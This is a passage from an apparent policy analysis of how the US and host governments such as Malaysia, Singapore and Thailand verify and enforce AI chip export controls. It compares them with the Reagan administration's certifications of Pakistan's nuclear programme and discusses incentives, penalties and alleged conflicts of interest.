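American inspectors may not be impartial either. BIS sometimes borrows staff from the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes exports. In a review of firearms exports, GAO found that without guidance for these staff, BIS lacked reasonable assurance that they were qualified and conducted checks impartially.

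### What an exporting state can verify for itself

The United States could now check the presence and location of many chips with little trust in the host. Nvidia has the serial numbers and can verify the chips' keys, and a quick reply to a landmark server, which can be outside the host country, shows that a chip is nearby. The host could still block the signals or refuse a visit, but officials would notice. Inexpensive, continuous checks would also help BIS's few officers decide which sites to visit.

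The amount of computing each customer uses is harder to verify, because the evidence comes from the operator's own records. If the host's law gives outsiders access to those records, they can compare them with chip counts and electricity use, which makes a large lie risky. Ownership is also hard to verify, because a company register may be accurate and still omit a private agreement about who controls a firm.

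Who benefits from the work remains almost entirely a matter of trust. The most useful leads have come from people and documents. An anonymous tip started Singapore's fraud case, and Bloomberg obtained documents that appear to show Moonshot renting restricted chips in China. Engineers, accountants and sales staff at a cloud company may know whose model they are training even when no meter can detect it. To make its promises about customers more credible, a host government could protect employees who report a hidden client and pay them a share of any fine.

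## Do host and exporting governments have reason to keep and test these promises?

Inspections, location checks and audits of customer records are useful only if officials want to know the results. A host government may earn more by ignoring a breach than by stopping it. An exporting government that approved the sales may not want to learn that the chips were diverted.

### What Malaysia stands to gain and lose

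Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026, 35.2% of all the investment it approved, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The United States was the largest foreign investor at about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore at around RM38 billion each.

Many of Malaysia's Chinese customers come for American chips, so if the chips stop arriving, Malaysia will eventually lose much of the Chinese business too. Its most profitable course is to keep both for as long as the United States does not object or does not notice.

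The national economy could survive a serious disruption. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that the American restrictions would take 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027 in its worst case, The Straits Times reported. That is less than a twentieth of the economy's recent growth of about 5% a year. The figure is probably so small partly because data centres employ few people and import their most expensive equipment. But CIMB's worst case assumes only that operations are disrupted for six months and that a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. A permanent loss of American chips would cost more.

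The losses would also fall heavily on a few companies. YTL Power, whose group rents data-centre space to Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week the scandal broke, according to The Straits Times. Such companies have a strong reason to lobby their government. They might ask it to satisfy the Americans so that chips keep coming, or not to ask about their Chinese customers.

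### The objection to enforcing another country's law

Singapore and Malaysia maintain that they have no duty to enforce controls that one country adopts alone. This is partly a matter of principle, but it also protects them commercially. A government that enforced American rules against Chinese companies could expect China to ask it to enforce Chinese rules against American companies.

The United States takes a similar view of foreign restrictions it dislikes. BIS itself enforces American rules that penalise companies for joining certain foreign boycotts, chiefly the Arab League's boycott of Israel. So American officials can't easily argue that all states should help enforce one another's trade restrictions.

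The objection is weaker against conditions of sale. Malaysiakini reported that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told reporters in November 2026 that anyone who wanted an American chip had to follow American rules, and that "whoever is willing to comply" could buy one. On this view, the operator accepts the conditions voluntarily and the Malaysian government enforces nothing. That protects Malaysia's sovereignty but makes its assurance less useful, because the United States needs the host's help most with companies that ignore the conditions.

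A host can avoid most of the difficulty by passing a neutral law, so that its officials are enforcing their own country's rules. For example, the law could require all importers to register advanced chips and make it a crime to lie about who is using them, without naming China or the United States.

### The licence requirement for five countries

BIS's November 2026 licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil gave host governments a more direct reason to cooperate. It also covers transfers within those countries, and BIS may add other countries, according to Legal 500. Because officials will consider each country's export controls and cooperation on enforcement, a Malaysian company's chances of getting chips will depend partly on what the Malaysian government does.

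According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, and their suppliers only have to report each month's transactions by the first business day of the next month. American companies can therefore keep expanding in Johor even if BIS considers Malaysian enforcement weak, though the separate limit on serving Chinese customers still applies.

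The exemption puts the pressure on local firms, which have the most influence over their own government, but it also gives their American competitors an advantage. ABES, a Brazilian software association representing about 2,000 companies, complained of unequal competition, and Brazil's government set up a task force to measure the effects, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). A host government might reasonably suspect that the rule is partly meant to win business for American cloud firms. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Congress in June 2025 that allies could buy AI chips if approved American operators ran the data centres and the cloud services connected to them, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*.

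BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion. It might restrict imports from them, impose new licence requirements or downgrade their export-control status. It could put the companies and individuals involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Import restrictions are a much broader threat than measures aimed at data centres, because they would also hurt exporters outside the chip trade, such as makers of furniture and rubber gloves.

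Malaysia had already tried to avoid such measures. By July 2025 the Commerce Department had drafted chip controls on Malaysia and Thailand, and Malaysia announced its export permit that month. According to Wong, an analyst at TA Securities saw the permit as an effort to avoid American controls. The UAE avoided a similar list in 2007 by drafting an export-control law. Malaysia's permit may have helped delay the American controls, but only for 16 months.

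### Nvidia's pause in shipments

In late November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had gone further than the rule required. According to the article, which CNA carried as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers had told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not allow their servers to be shipped. Nvidia declined to comment. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary, though *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (Indian Defense News, 2026) quoted a source who said there was a way to release the delayed orders eventually.

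Nvidia had good reason to be cautious, because a data centre's inadequate answers about its customers now count against the supplier. An executive at a cloud company told the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply for the licence that existing data centres need by February.

The pause affected companies with very different customers. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company, had planned to rent computing power to ByteDance, and some of its bankers stopped providing about $500 million of credit. The pause could also delay work by Firmus Grid, an Nvidia-backed company that is developing two Malaysian data centres for OpenAI and has agreed to rent computing power in the region to Meta.

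The four governments responded differently to the new rule and the pause:

| Government | Response | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Told data centres to follow American rules and asked American officials to explain them | Whether Malaysia will punish those that don't |
| Thailand | Promised to scrutinise importers of advanced chips and act against re-exports | Who is renting chips that stay in Thailand |
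| Singapore | Planned to negotiate "trusted access" for its companies | What Singapore would offer in return |
| Indonesia | Said before the pause that it was committed to responsible trade | Almost everything |

The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* quotes Kirida Bhaopichitr, the vice-minister for commerce who made Thailand's promise. She warned that new data centres might not be finished without American approval for their chips. Her promise concerned re-exports, but the White House alleged in July that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand.

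Johari initially welcomed the American rule, saying it would give investors "clear direction", according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He said this about a week before reports of the pause.

### Do country-wide penalties reward honest governments?

The threat of a penalty gives a government a reason to enforce its promise only if enforcement makes the penalty much less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict enforcement would cost a country $50 million a year in Chinese business, and that the United States might cut off chips worth $200 million a year to that country's economy.

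| Chance of a cut-off if the host tolerates diversion | Chance if it enforces its promise | Expected loss if it tolerates diversion | Expected loss if it enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | $100 million | $70 million |
| 50% | 40% | $100 million | $130 million |

In the first row, the government saves money by enforcing its promise. In the second, the United States is just as likely to punish diversion, but the government does better by tolerating it because an honest government faces almost the same risk. With these numbers, enforcement saves money only if it lowers the chance of a cut-off by more than 25 percentage points.

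The five-country list does little by itself to create such a gap, because it includes both Singapore, which has brought prosecutions, and Indonesia, which has made only vague commitments. BIS can still distinguish between them when it reviews applications, so a cooperative government would have to see a benefit there. If Singaporean companies got decisions in a month while Indonesian companies waited six months, other governments would notice.

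A good argument for penalising a whole country is that only its government can require all importers to report their chips. Honest operators that lose business may also press the government to act. But some honest operators would lose their chip supply through no fault of their own, for example because another company's tenant lied about a customer.

The threat could also discourage governments from looking for diversion. A ministry that reports 500 missing chips shows that its inspectors work, but it also gives BIS evidence that chips go missing there. If BIS treats the report as proof that the government tolerates diversion, other ministries will search less carefully. BIS could avoid this by promising not to penalise a country for a breach that its own officials found, reported promptly and prosecuted.

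Operators have a similar reason to keep quiet, and most have signed confidentiality agreements with their customers. The Straits Times reported that Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, suggested a secure and confidential reporting system that would let the Malaysian authorities identify affected sites without exposing commercial secrets.

### How the United States certified Pakistan

The exporting government also has to want to know whether the host is keeping its promises. The best-documented example of a government that often didn't is the United States, in its policy towards Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1980s. Pakistan was the main route for American aid to the guerrillas fighting Soviet troops in Afghanistan, and its military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, repeatedly promised not to build a nuclear weapon.

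American officials did not believe him. In 1982 President Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia with intelligence that Pakistani agents were ordering bomb components abroad. Zia admitted that the information "must be true" and then denied everything. Walters concluded that Zia either did not know the facts or was a "superb and patriotic liar". That December Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan there was "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his assurances. The records are in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*.

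In September 1984 Reagan tried to get a more specific promise by writing to Zia about a 5% limit on uranium enrichment, which is enough for reactor fuel but not for a bomb. Kenneth Adelman, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted Reagan to threaten a cut in aid, but the letter contained no explicit threat. Zia replied that Pakistan had no intention of making a nuclear device and would do nothing to "embarrass" the administration. He did not mention the 5% limit, according to *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015).

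In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler amendment, which stopped aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would reduce the risk of its getting one. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified this every year from 1985 to 1989.

The 1987 certification was the hardest to reconcile with the evidence. In July, American officials arrested Arshad Pervez, who was trying to buy a special steel used in uranium centrifuges. In August, Under Secretary of State Michael Armacost told Zia that the United States had information that Pakistan had enriched uranium above 90%. Zia replied that the Americans would "have to accept my word". On 17 December, the day a jury convicted Pervez, Reagan told Congress that Pakistan had no device. (Pervez later won a retrial and pleaded no contest to one charge.) A State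 Department intelligence memorandum from that December concluded that the purchasing network could not exist without the Pakistani government's "approval, protection, and funding", according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013).

According to the Wilson Center's account, officials did not press harder because they feared that if Pakistan told them the truth, the president could no longer make the certification. In the spring of 1987, senior State Department officials worried that Zia might soon break his pledge "not to embarrass the President", and they had come to see publicity as at least as serious a problem as the uranium.

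Bush certified Pakistan again on 5 October 1989, eight months after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan (*Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*, 1989), but he did not do so in 1990. That October the United States stopped an aid programme that had been worth $581 million the previous year, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

Pakistan's foreign secretary acknowledged in February 1992 that the country had had "a capability in 1989", according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). In a British record of talks with an American official, Pakistani officials said that for domestic political reasons they could not destroy the bomb cores they held (Nonpro Archive's *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023)). Neither statement proves that the certifications were false, because a country can hold components without having assembled a device. The law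 required only a narrow certification, which a president could make while Pakistan moved closer to a bomb.

The administration had a serious defence. It had a war to support, and Reagan argued that aid was the best way to dissuade Pakistan from acquiring a bomb. Pakistan did not test one until 1998, but that was almost eight years after the 1990 aid cut-off, so the aid may not explain its restraint.

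In 1987 Congressman James Leach discussed a different law, which required the United States to cut off aid over illegal nuclear purchases. He thought such a severe penalty made a presidential waiver "virtually inevitable", and suggested smaller sanctions, such as a partial cut in aid. In January 1988 Reagan found that Pakistan had triggered that law and waived the penalty at the same time. Chip export controls could have a similar problem. If an official's only possible response to a breach is to cut off a whole country, the official has a strong reason to find that no breach occurred. Suspending shipments to one operator would be much easier to approve.

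### Business interests near the chip decisions

The United States has a large commercial interest in accepting assurances about chips. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, although that includes some sales in Taiwan and China. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* reports that the preliminary agreement with the UAE in May 2025 provided for 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. It also points out that such sales give the United States leverage, because the Gulf states cannot buy comparable chips in large numbers elsewhere.

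Press reports in 2026 raised a more specific concern about the private interests of people close to the decisions. *Nvidia row*, by Swanson, Krolik and Mozur in the New York Times, reported that Lutnick had favoured weaker controls on data centres in Southeast Asia than some of his colleagues wanted. Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm he used to lead and his sons now run, does business with several data-centre companies in the region. One is Bitdeer, a Singaporean firm that plans to open a data centre in southern Malaysia in 2027 to supply a Chinese technology company. Cantor acted as a sales agent for a Bitdeer share offering of up to $1 billion in 2026.

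The reporters found no evidence that these dealings influenced Lutnick. The Commerce Department says he sold his interests in Cantor and has not discussed Nvidia with the firm, according to Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick pushed for ease in curbs on US AI chips rule*. Lutnick could also have favoured weaker controls because he wanted American companies to sell more chips.

Some of Lutnick's colleagues were still dissatisfied. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said many departments had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but "Commerce had the pen". The Commerce and Justice Departments defended Lutnick's record in a joint statement that credited the administration with charging 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, Hindustan Times reported. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List about two weeks later, after the scandal had become public.

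*UAE-linked firm bought major stake in Trump family crypto company* (Jaramillo, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation for CNN. Four days before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, an investment firm linked to the UAE agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The buyers were associates of Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman. The Journal reported that they paid $187 million up front to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to entities belonging to the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. It also reported that Tahnoon was pressing the United States for AI chips.

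World Liberty confirmed the investment but said any link to chip decisions was "100% false" and that neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in the deal. The White House said the president's children manage his assets in a trust and that he has no conflicts of interest. The White House counsel said Witkoff had sold his stake and did not take part in official matters that could affect his finances.

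The United States approved large chip sales to the UAE after the investment, but that timing does not show that the investment led to the approval. The administration also wanted Emirati investment and military cooperation, and American companies wanted the sales. Still, the investment makes the lack of public complaints about G42 harder to interpret. An official who found a problem in the company's reports would have to raise it in an administration whose president's family had been in business with the company's chairman. Some officials would raise it anyway, but outsiders cannot tell whether any official has found such a problem.

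Review by people without a stake in the sales would help. Adelman's agency had no aid programme to protect, and it warned Reagan repeatedly that Zia was lying. But Reagan could ignore its advice, and the public learned of much of it only decades later. For chips, Congress could require BIS to give the licence conditions and inspection results to GAO, whose auditors work for Congress rather than the president.

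### Why changing rules weaken the reward

Host governments have their own complaint about reliability, because the Commerce Department has changed its policy several times in two years. It abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule and withdrew a later draft that would have relied on government assurances. It also extended its blacklists to affiliates of listed companies in September 2025, then suspended that change in November for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security (2025)).

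Malaysia's trade ministry said in 2025, with good reason, that clear and consistent policies were essential for the technology sector. A Malaysian minister who turned away a Chinese customer early in 2026 would have seen the United States consider selling chips directly to Chinese firms, and then impose a licence requirement on Malaysia anyway.

Suppose the host in the invented example thinks there is an even chance that American policy will change and make the host's conduct irrelevant. Only half of the $200 million then depends on what the host does. Even with the favourable odds of 50% and 10%, tolerating diversion now has an expected cost of $50 million, while enforcement costs $60 million. The government would therefore break a promise it would have kept if American policy were stable.

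Some of the changes were reasonable responses to new evidence, and a government that doesn't know what BIS will do next might enforce its promises more strictly to be safe. But investors in a data centre need to know whether it will have access to chips for years, and a host can't present strict enforcement to them as an advantage if it brings no lasting access. BIS could offer fixed-term licences to operators in countries with a working chip register, and end them early only if it finds a breach. A later administration could still withdraw the licences, but it would have to take them from named companies, many of them Nvidia customers.
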